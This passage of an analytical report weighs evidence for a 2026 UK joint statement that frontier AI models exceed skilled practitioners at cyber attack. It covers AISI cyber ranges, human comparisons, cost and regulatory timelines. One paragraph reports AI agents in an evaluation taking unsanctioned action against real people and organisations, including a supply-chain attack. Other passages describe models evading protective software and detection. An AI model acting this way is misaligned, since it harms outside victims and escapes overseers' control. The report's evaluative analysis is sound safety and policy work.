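Both ranges begin after the attacker has got into the network, so AISI did not measure whether models could get in, for example by tricking an employee or breaking into a machine connected to the internet. AISI also explicitly directed the models to attack, so the results don't show whether a model would start an attack on its own or whether a developer's safeguards would stop a customer who asked for one.

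The networks were also small, and their designers had included weaknesses that left at least one route to the end. A real company's network might have no such route, or only one that depends on a flaw nobody has discovered yet. A network with thousands of machines instead of 20 would also have more dead ends, though more possible routes as well.

Most importantly, the simulations left out defenders. Nobody was watching the network, no security software was working against the model, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. At a well-run bank, software looks for odd behaviour, such as an office computer suddenly trying to log in to dozens of servers. Staff can then disconnect the computer and cancel the passwords it has used.

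Even modest monitoring could greatly reduce a model's chance of completing a long attack. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then ended the attack, only about 19% of attacks would get through all the steps unnoticed. A model that would otherwise complete 30% of its attacks would then complete about 6%. The 5% is invented, and real attacks involve many more actions than AISI's 32 steps, but the risk of discovery builds up with each step, as the risk of failure does.

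The results are still useful even though the simulated networks were undefended. Many organisations have weak defences and nobody watching at night, so an undefended network is a plausible stand-in for them. AISI also gave the models no reason to avoid detection. A model that knew it could be caught might choose slower, less conspicuous methods, and AISI's results don't measure how much ability it would lose by doing so.

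Taking these limits into account, AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had network access. It could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI repeated this caveat on 13 May, when it had the stronger results for the newer checkpoint. Officials preparing the joint statement could therefore have read both the results and the caveat. They had good public evidence that a model could carry out a long attack unaided, but none from AISI that it could do so against active defenders.

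AISI had wanted to include defences for some time. Ghanem described ranges with defensive tools in February 2025, but the results AISI published in spring 2026 came from ranges without them. In April, AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models, and said it would build hardened and monitored ones.

### Zero Energy and the hardened network

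AISI published its first results from a much harder range on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as a simulated company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Before the test, the designers worked through how an attacker might approach the network and had its security design reviewed, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report.

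*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

| Model | Completed Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
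|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | never | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's total is 11 because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). By the same method as before, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 76% and 100%. Even at 76%, it would be more reliable on this network than Mythos Preview appeared to be on the much easier one in May.

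Zero Energy has no planted route, unlike the older range, The Last Ones, where a model had to find a path that the designers knew about. The models on Zero Energy had to discover weaknesses that experienced professionals had overlooked when they tried to secure the network. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

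The conditions still favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions, and tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The error made the network less secure than its designers intended, which weakens the claim that the models broke a hardened network. However, if the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, it was not enough for that model to succeed.

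How long the attacks took would matter a great deal if defenders were present. The quickest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes, but half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or longer. A security team working around the clock would have had most of a day to notice one of these longer attacks, while a company with no staff working overnight might not have noticed until the next morning.

The NCSC took the results seriously despite the test conditions. In its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that frontier models' progress changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

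The models that completed Zero Energy came out months after the joint statement, so their results cannot support it in hindsight. If anything, the results suggest that the models available in May could not yet complete Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5, failed every attempt, so GPT-5.5 would probably have failed too. It is less clear whether the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview would have failed, because it had done better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, and AISI's report covers only the three OpenAI models.

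### Tests that included some defences

Other researchers have tested models against at least some defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), by a team at Fudan University in China, describes eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, plus 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The team tested six frontier AI systems with the same instructions and budgets. Some altered their attack code to get past protective software on the machines. Some found vulnerabilities that the researchers had not meant to include, a few of which were previously unknown flaws in popular software.

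This partly answers the objection about missing defences by showing that protective software does not always stop a model, because the model can change its approach when blocked. But software that blocks known attacks is only one kind of defence. Unlike a security team, it does not investigate a strange login or decide to disconnect part of a network.

Irregular's results are less favourable to the models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time on Irregular's challenges in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On challenges in evading detection, it succeeded only 52% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on these, and GPT-5.5 scored 54% in the spring.

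Those figures suggest that between spring and autumn models got much better at breaking in, but not at staying hidden. But Irregular may have changed its challenges during that time. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol 85% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and the older GPT-5.5 92%, which would be odd if the challenges were identical. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, because Irregular reported both scores together.

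Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI found that it completed a hardened network every time. The two results are probably compatible, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, AISI's network had a setup error, and a company network with many machines gives an attacker more chances than a single well-protected target. Irregular still concluded that attackers using GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

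Later in 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It then examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or suppliers they rely on. The incident shows that a model can carry an attack beyond the network its testers built, but it doesn't provide a success rate against defended systems to compare with the results from the ranges.

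## Whether the models exceeded a skilled practitioner

Only a comparison with people can show that a model exceeds a skilled practitioner. AISI ran its narrow tasks and cyber ranges without human competitors. By 15 May, other researchers had tested AI systems directly against people, but with models older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The authorities therefore had good measurements of the newest models, but good comparisons with people only for older ones.

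### Skill on a set task

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 99% of its attempts at AISI's practitioner tasks and about 70% of its attempts at the expert tasks. The practitioner tasks suit people with three to ten years in cyber security, and the expert tasks call for more than ten. If these labels are right, someone with five years' experience should solve most of the practitioner tasks but few of the expert ones, so GPT-5.5 would outscore them. This is the simplest argument for the authorities' claim about skill. The figures were public about two weeks before the statement.

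The argument depends on those labels because AISI's 13 May post gives no success rate for the human experts AISI timed. The suite also favours breadth, since a single model attempts every field, while someone who has spent five years attacking websites may know little about cryptography. A model could therefore score higher overall than every specialist and still do worse than each of them in their own field.

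In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made the comparison directly. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and gave several AI systems the same job. They judged everyone on up to ten hours of work. Each valid flaw earned points for how hard it was to find and exploit, plus a severity bonus from 1 for a purely informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Competitors lost points if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it.

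The researchers entered two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands out work to other copies. One version used only GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models.

| Competitor | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| Median professional | – | 59.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
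| Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and the one who beat it had begun studying the network before the official start. Results depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS and two when it ran in Codex, and it came last when it ran in a third system. An attacker with poor software would get much less out of the same model, though the authorities attributed the capabilities to "models".

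The professionals and the AI also missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the page's graphical interface, reported some minor faults there and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because its encryption was too outdated for their browsers to connect.

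This study is probably the best support for the claim that AI had passed a typical professional, and the study had been public for five months by the time of the warning. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would presumably have done better than the 2025 models it used. But ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and a normal test of this kind lasts one to two weeks.

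Student competitions support the claim less well. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on the 17 new challenges of a live university contest. The best agent earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place. But 34 of the 41 contestants who joined the study were undergraduates, and only three rated as experts on the researchers' scale. Beating them is weak evidence that an agent exceeds a skilled practitioner. Palisade Research also organised contests between AI agents and people, and the agents beat most of their human rivals, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

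### Against the best specialists

The evidence is weaker when the comparison is with the most skilled practitioners. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box gave human-only teams and teams with AI agents the same 36 challenges over 72 hours. People supervised the agents, so the contest compared people using AI with people working without it. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of each group. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

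The gap may narrow at the top partly because there were only 36 challenges to solve. When the best human teams solve nearly all of them, AI teams cannot lead by much. But that limit doesn't explain why the best AI team finished four challenges behind the best human team.

Those agents ran on models from 2025. For Mythos Preview, the public evidence was mostly the opinion of people who had used it. Anthropic claimed that the model surpassed "all but the most skilled humans". Mozilla considered it as capable as the best researchers but had not seen it find a flaw that those researchers could not have found. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in June and called the model's ability to find flaws "perhaps comparable" to an elite researcher's. All three assessments are consistent with a few people being as good or better. The joint statement compared the models only with a skilled practitioner, so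 these assessments do not contradict it.

### Replacing a team in a real intrusion

Criminals who break into a bank usually divide the work. One person may get the first password, another may move through the network, and others handle the stolen data or the ransom. A model that replaced them would have to do all of this while the bank's staff tried to stop it.

No public test by 15 May came close to that. AISI started the models inside the network and left out the defenders. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, compared this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Lin and colleagues used a real network with real security software, but its IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would normally have stopped.

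Early users also found that the models needed skilled people to work with them. XBOW, the security company that had tested Mythos Preview with ten experts, found that the model was worse at confirming that an exploit worked than at auditing code, and was sometimes too literal. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed, and it then found all four. ARTEMIS had the technical ability to exploit the flaws but had not identified where to look, and an experienced colleague could provide that guidance.

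The claim that the models exceeded a skilled practitioner was well supported for set technical tasks, plausible for a professional's ordinary work of finding flaws, and unsupported for a complete attack on a defended company. The authorities' phrase, what a practitioner "could achieve", covers all three kinds of work.

### Speed

In AISI's April evaluation, which Bailey later cited, GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI said a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it, according to Digital Today. The model was about 70 times faster than that estimate, and the run cost $1.73.

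A single task does not represent all hacking, and this one suited a model especially well because reverse engineering is mostly reading and calculation. The model has the whole program in front of it and can work as fast as its hardware allows. In a network attack, even a fast model must wait for a scan to finish, a password to be cracked or an employee to log in. The figure of 70 could also be quite inaccurate, because twelve hours is the length of the longest task in AISI's suite, and AISI has the fewest human timings for tasks that long.

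Suppose a model speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If one step becomes 70 times faster and originally took half the time of an attack, the whole attack goes about twice as fast. If the step took 90% of the time, the attack goes about nine times as fast. These shares are invented, but they show how a 70-fold gain on one step can become a much smaller gain on a whole attack.

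The contests suggest smaller gains. The best AI-assisted teams in Hack The Box's event worked three to four times faster than the best human-only teams. But among all teams that solved anything, those with AI were slightly slower. Tang and colleagues' agents needed about a fifth of the human teams' total working time. In the university network study, most of the simpler AI systems stopped early, one within 20 minutes, because they had no further approaches to try.

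Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, said in Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) that ransomware attacks already happen in under an hour and that most threats do not use AI. Attacks that rely on known methods and stolen passwords involve little analysis that a model could speed up. The claim that models are significantly faster fits individual technical tasks, especially reading code and writing exploits, much better than it fits intrusions.

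### Scale

A practitioner can work on one problem at a time, while a company can run as many copies of a model as its money and hardware allow. In the university study, ARTEMIS started another agent whenever a scan found something interesting, and it ran up to eight at once. One of the professionals noted a vulnerable server but moved on to something else and never returned to it.

Running attempts in parallel also saves time. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts, ten attempts in a row might take days, but ten at once take only as long as the slowest. This works best for finding flaws in code, because an attacker can search a copy of the software on a private machine, unseen by the target. Ten simultaneous attacks on one bank's network would be far more conspicuous than one. Running many attempts at once therefore helps an attacker more before a break-in than during it, unless the attacker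 spreads them across many companies.

In the week of the statement, Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access, told Axios (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026) that it had found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with the five to ten it usually found in a month. Some of that increase probably came from the extra effort people put in when they try a new tool.

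People still had to check the results. About 30% of the models' findings at Palo Alto Networks were false positives, though the share fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. Cisco warned that a frontier model's false claims are confident and plausible, and common enough to make "unreviewed output worthless". Its researchers got better results by telling the models to make checkable claims and then check them. If each finding takes a person two hours to review, 1,000 findings take about a year of one person's working time.

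An attacker has less checking to do than a bank, which has to assess every report because ignoring a real one leaves it exposed. The attacker needs only one working exploit and can test it on a copy of the software. The need for human checking therefore limits the scale at which defenders can use the models more than it limits attackers, and the authorities' claim is strongest for automated searches of software. Lee Klarich, chief product officer at Palo Alto Networks, also expected hostile hackers to learn the tools faster than defenders had, because hackers already know how to exploit software.

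### Cost

In AISI's open-weight study, a long simulated attack that used 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The study gives no price for Mythos Preview. It also came out in July, so it can only test the May claim in hindsight.

AISI and Irregular measure cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Opus 4.6 cost $85 a run but never completed The Last Ones in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos Preview each did so three times in ten. If each of their runs also cost $85, their cost per success would be about $283.

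Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, so a run that used tokens in the same way would cost about $425. Lin and colleagues calculate that a penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, costs about $60 an hour, based on the average American salary for the job. AISI estimates that the range would take a person 20 hours.

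| Who attempts The Last Ones | Cost of one attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6's price with a 30% success rate | $85 | 30% | $283 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | $425 | 30% | $1,417 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | $425 | 60% | $708 |
| Human expert, 20 hours at $60 | $1,200 | assumed 100% | $1,200 |

On these assumptions, the earlier Mythos Preview cost slightly more than the person, and the newer version cost about 40% less. Different assumptions could change this result. The earlier version would be cheaper than any expert who cost more than about $71 an hour, and an outside specialist may well charge double that. But the success rate is very uncertain because it is based on only ten attempts. At 11%, the bottom of the plausible range, each success would cost nearly $3,900. The models could also cost less than the table shows, because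 a run that reaches the end early does not use all its tokens.

The model's cost leaves out the software it runs in, someone to set it up and watch it, and the computers used to launch the attack. An attacker would also have to pay for initial access to the network, which AISI supplied, and for replacing any accounts the developer closed. The employee's wage leaves out equipment, training and management, and the table makes no allowance for the expert failing. Neither figure accounts for the consequences of getting caught.

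The saving is far clearer on short tasks. Twelve hours at $60 an hour costs $720, more than 400 times the cost of GPT-5.5's run. Running Tang and colleagues' second-placed agent for an entire contest cost $96.32. In its June test of AI agents, RAND spent less than $20 on all the hacking challenges combined, each of which took under an hour.

The university study shows why the best results from different systems should not be combined. It highlights that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. But that figure is for the GPT-5 version, which scored below the median professional. The version that beat nine people cost $59 an hour. Neither version was both clearly better than a typical professional and much cheaper.

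The authorities did not limit their claim of "significantly" lower cost in this way. By May the claim was true of many short tasks, but the public figures did not establish it for a long attack with the most capable model.

### The governor's qualifications in July

According to the FCA's text of the joint statement, the models "are already exceeding" what a practitioner could achieve, at lower cost. Eight weeks later, Bailey told the Treasury Committee that frontier AI had planned and carried out exploits on its own "in testing environments", and that attackers could therefore "in theory" use it against institutions. He wrote that success in simulations does not by itself show that the models could reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world, and that the models can be expensive to use at scale, which could limit sustained use by attackers with less money.

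The two documents are easier to reconcile on skill than on cost. A model can be better than a practitioner at finding and exploiting flaws and still be unable to attack a well-defended bank reliably, since many practitioners could not do that alone either. But readers would not have inferred this limit from the May sentence, because the authorities compared the model with a person and left out the test conditions.

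Almost any criminal group could afford one Mythos Preview attempt at $425, but the same attempt against 1,000 companies would cost $425,000, before any expenses the table leaves out. Bailey may have had sustained use of this kind in mind. The May text, however, claims "greater scale, and lower cost" together, and Bailey's letter is a reason to doubt that a poorly funded attacker could have both.

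Bailey warned that these limits might not last, because the models had already overcome constraints that once seemed important. According to a footnote, AI was also speeding up parts of AI research. His advice to firms in July was therefore no milder than the advice in May, though he described the evidence more carefully.

### What security researchers made of the claim

Many sceptics thought officials were treating a gradual improvement as a sudden break, though few denied that the models were good. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American in April that a large fraction of his colleagues saw Mythos as "pretty much more of the same". In the week after the statement, a vulnerability researcher with early access told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years".

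That researcher also said that Mythos found more than earlier models did, and with simpler instructions, so a less skilled person could get good results from it. Epoch AI accepted in June that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but considered Mythos Preview clearly better at turning them into exploits. It also counted published flaws rated high or critical at 21 organisations, and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch cautioned that the extra money spent on searching could explain much of that rise. The authorities wrote only that current models had the ability, so whether it arrived in April or had been building for a year hardly affects their claim.

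Another objection was that attackers had never been limited by their ability to find flaws. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that companies already know of many flaws that they "just don't fix", and that Mythos does little to stop criminals who trick people. Isaac Evans, founder of the security firm Semgrep, saw "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He called the model a real technical advance but thought nothing known about its use in the field justified the official response.

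By then there was some evidence of criminal use. On 11 May Google announced that it caught a major cybercrime group using AI to discover a previously unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale. Reuters reported this as the first case of its kind. The case weakens the argument that criminals have no use for new flaws, though one case does not show that AI had changed what they could generally do. The pile of unfixed flaws that Lindner describes can also support the warning, because a model that writes exploits cheaply makes every old flaw more dangerous.

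Swire and Martin both pointed to incentives. Security chiefs and companies that sell security products have good reason to stress the worst case, and Martin said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting disaster. These incentives are a fair reason to discount Anthropic's announcement and the vendors' accounts of their own results. They apply less to AISI, which sells nothing and published the limits of its tests alongside the scores. Martin still called the model "a big deal", and Swire thought every defender should take it seriously.

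The security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie raised the objection most relevant to banks. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026), they argued that models work best on software resembling their training data, such as popular browsers and open-source projects, and that Mythos on its own would probably do worst on bespoke financial systems and regional banks' software. They also noted that Anthropic had not published the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output, without which nobody could tell how much skilled human help it needed.

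Schneier and Lie did not conclude that banks were safe, because an attacker who already understood a bank's unusual systems could supply the knowledge the model lacked and get much further with its help. One of their readers doubted that attacking such software required a Mythos-level model, since in that reader's experience it was typically very insecure. Banks also run the same browsers, operating systems and open-source libraries as everyone else, and the models had already proved effective against those.

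## How the evidence reached the financial authorities

The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA do not test AI models, so they relied on others to tell them what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could do. They learned this in the about five weeks between Anthropic's announcement on 7 April and the joint statement on 15 May. Before then, MPs and officials had worried mostly about financial firms using AI badly, and much less about hackers using it against those firms.

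### Before Mythos Preview

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused all three authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* (2026), the committee thought this approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, at a time when over 75% of UK financial firms used AI. Most of the harms listed in SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) come from firms' own systems or from public chatbots. They include decisions that nobody explains to the customer, the exclusion of disadvantaged people and unregulated financial advice.

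The committee also raised cyber security, but as a side effect of firms adopting AI. FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis* reports the committee's warning that AI had made firms more vulnerable to attack and too reliant on a few American technology companies. The stress tests it asked for covered automated market shocks, in which many firms' trading systems might make the same decision at once.

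The FPC had a similar focus when it met on 27 March. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) lists four ways in which AI could threaten financial stability: its use by banks and insurers, its use in markets, failures at AI suppliers, and cyber risks. The FPC considered evidence on all four, but its published conclusions are about adoption. It found little sign that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system as a whole, partly because firms considered the technology too unpredictable for important decisions. It asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. It published no finding about what attackers could do with AI.

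Bailey and the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, attended that meeting, as did a non-voting Treasury official. All three later signatories were therefore represented there, seven weeks before the joint statement. Anthropic had by then been using Mythos Preview internally for a month, but the FPC probably did not know about the model. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) dated the Bank's focus on frontier AI and cyber risk to the release of Mythos.

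On 16 April, the committee published the authorities' replies to its report (UK Parliament, *AI in financial services*, 2025). The Bank rejected the "wait and see" label, and the Treasury disputed that the overall framework was ineffective (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach to AI*, 2026). In the Bank's letter, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said it was already running simulations. These would focus on "herding", where AI agents worsen a market fall by all selling together (Bruce, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Breeden also wrote that the Bank was including AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests (quoted in PYMNTS, *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*).

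The Bank probably wrote that passage before Anthropic announced Mythos, although it appeared nine days afterwards. In July, Bailey attributed almost the same sentence to a letter of 1 April. The Bank's plan to test for AI-related cyber attacks therefore seems to predate the model.

Hillier, the committee's chair, did make the connection, citing Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was developing. Her sharper criticism was of the Treasury's "apparent inertia" in not yet bringing any company into the Critical Third Parties regime, which lets regulators oversee technology suppliers that much of the financial system depends on. The Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told the committee that the government expected to make its first decisions during 2026.

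### From Washington to the Bank of England

The table shows the main steps between the announcement and the joint statement.

| Date | What happened | Who received the information |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | The public |
| 7 April | The US Treasury and Federal Reserve held a meeting on cyber risk | Heads of large American banks |
| 14 April | Bailey spoke at Columbia University in New York | The audience and press |
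| 15 April | Kendall and Jarvis wrote an open letter citing AISI | All UK businesses |
| 22 April | CMORG met | Financial firms, authorities and the NCSC |
| End of April | AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 | The public |
| Around the start of May | The NCSC warned of a "patch wave" | All organisations |
| Early May | CMORG met again | A wider group of firms, authorities, the NCSC and AISI |
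| 11 May | The NCSC published advice on finding flaws with AI | All organisations |
| 13 May | AISI published its update on the pace of progress | The public |
| 14 May | CMORG held a webinar | Regulated financial firms |
| 15 May | The authorities issued the joint statement | Regulated firms and market infrastructure |

AISI was probably the first part of the British government to see what Mythos Preview could do. In its 13 May post, AISI described its April evaluation as "pre-deployment testing", which suggests it had the model before Anthropic's partners did. But AISI belongs to the science department, and it is not clear when its findings first reached the Treasury, the Bank or the FCA.

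American banks got an official warning on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, gathered Wall Street leaders in Washington to make sure they knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models. The White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting in a television interview quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), and said the bankers were already in town. Bessent and Powell could therefore have called the meeting at short notice, but they had probably heard about the model before the public did.

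The American officials also encouraged banks to use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems, and some Wall Street banks soon began testing it, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). On 29 May, Reuters reported Bailey as saying that British banks still did not have the model. He said that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis and that the delay seemed to come from the process with the US administration. British banks therefore could not have given the authorities their own results from Mythos before the joint statement.

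The Bank and the US Treasury jointly chair the G7's group of cyber experts. That would have been an obvious route for the American warning to reach London, though Bailey did not say whether it came that way. By 13 April the Bank was planning to discuss Mythos at CMORG and at CMORG's AI taskforce, with the UK Treasury, the FCA and the NCSC present. Insurance Journal reported this plan from one unnamed source, but the CMORG meeting took place as described.

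Bailey gave his first widely reported view on 14 April. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes his fear that Anthropic may have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world ...". He said he woke up to the news on, he thought, "last Friday", which was 10 April. That was three days after the announcement and the day Bloomberg reported on the Washington meeting. He may have learned of the model from the news rather than from a British official, though an offhand remark at a public event is weak evidence of this.

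Bailey was also less certain than the headline quotation suggests. At the same event, he said the issue was "to what extent" the model could identify vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit (Palyekar and Parashuraman, 2026, *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*). In the joint statement it signed a month later, the Bank treated this as settled.

### What the ministers took from AISI

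The open letter of 15 April included AISI's findings in official advice for business. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before, and they cited a doubling time of four months. AISI had compared Mythos with other models, but the ministers made a comparison with human work, writing that new models were "becoming capable" of tasks that had previously required rare expertise, at a speed and scale that would have been impossible a year earlier.

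Three of the joint statement's four claims were therefore already in the ministers' letter in a milder form. The financial authorities added the claim about lower cost, and replaced "becoming capable" of expert work with "already exceeding" a skilled practitioner. They may have started from the ministers' wording, but speed and scale are such common terms in discussions of AI and hacking that the resemblance is weak evidence that they did.

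Kendall and Jarvis also told businesses in the letter that regulators would issue advice for the sectors they regulate. The joint statement fits that description, so by mid-April the government probably expected some kind of advice for financial firms. However, no Treasury minister signed the letter, and the joint statement does not mention it.

Most of the ministers' advice was familiar: discuss cyber risk at board level, get the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, and sign up for the NCSC's free warning service. They said they recommended the same defences against AI-driven attacks as against ordinary ones. The letter's warning may have been much stronger than those in earlier government advice, but it gave a large bank little new to do.

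### From "prepared" to "need to take action"

CMORG met a week after the letter. Its co-chairs, the Bank and the industry body UK Finance, then said that the financial services industry was "prepared for these developments and emerging cyber risks more broadly". Bloomberg reported the statement under the headline *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). James (2026) reported that the group had agreed firms should continue to focus on effective practices, including using AI for defence and exploring ways to automate their response to attacks. The co-chairs also pointed firms to guidance from the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which financial firms around the world use to share information about threats.

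Just over three weeks later, the Bank joined the Treasury and the FCA in telling firms that they "need to take action". The two messages do not strictly contradict each other, because the co-chairs were describing the industry as a whole, while the authorities warned in particular about firms that had underinvested in the basics of cyber security. But the co-chairs did not say in April that some firms were exposed, and a board that read only their statement would have had little reason to act quickly.

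In the meantime, AISI's report on GPT-5.5 had shown that a second company had a model of similar ability, and AISI's 13 May update had reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks. These results probably contributed to the change in tone. But the update came only two days before the joint statement, and three authorities are unlikely to have written and agreed a text in that time. If the results in the update influenced the statement, AISI had probably shared them privately beforehand.

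The difference may also be partly due to who was speaking. UK Finance represents the banks, and both co-chairs had reason to calm the public after two weeks of alarming headlines. The joint statement came from the authorities alone and was meant to make firms act. Without a record of the discussions, it is hard to say how much of the change came from new evidence.

CMORG almost certainly met twice. James reported in April that the group would meet again in early May with a broader range of participants. In July, Bailey wrote that CMORG had brought together firms, authorities, the NCSC and AISI in May and had held its webinar afterwards. He could have misdated the April meeting, but the plan for a second meeting makes that unlikely. The second meeting must have taken place before the webinar on 14 May.

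The May meeting was probably more important in getting the evidence to the authorities, because Bailey listed AISI among those present. James's account of the April meeting mentions the NCSC but not AISI. If both lists are complete, May was the first time AISI's testers met the authorities and firms together in CMORG. They could have explained their results and caveats in person shortly before the joint statement. Neither Bailey nor James described what AISI said, so its influence on the statement's wording is an inference from the timing and attendance.

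The webinar then passed on practical advice to a wider audience of regulated firms. The authorities recommended it the next day, which suggests that they had coordinated the two. CMORG's tone had changed by 4 June, when A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) described new guidance from the group. CMORG told firms that they might need to fix flaws in days instead of weeks. The need for a speed-up that large suggests that the industry was not fully prepared in April.

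### What the NCSC's notes contributed

The three NCSC notes named in the joint statement explain much of its advice to firms, but not its claim about skilled practitioners.

In the note on patches, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, argued that software companies had for years favoured short-term gains over resilience, leaving many hidden flaws. He said AI would expose these in quick succession, and organisations would have to install many updates in a short time. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC told organisations to deal with internet-facing systems first and to automate updates where they could. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, the NCSC also told them to plan for quicker, more frequent and larger-scale updates, to replace old systems that could not be patched, and to seek assurances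 from suppliers, including suppliers of open-source software.

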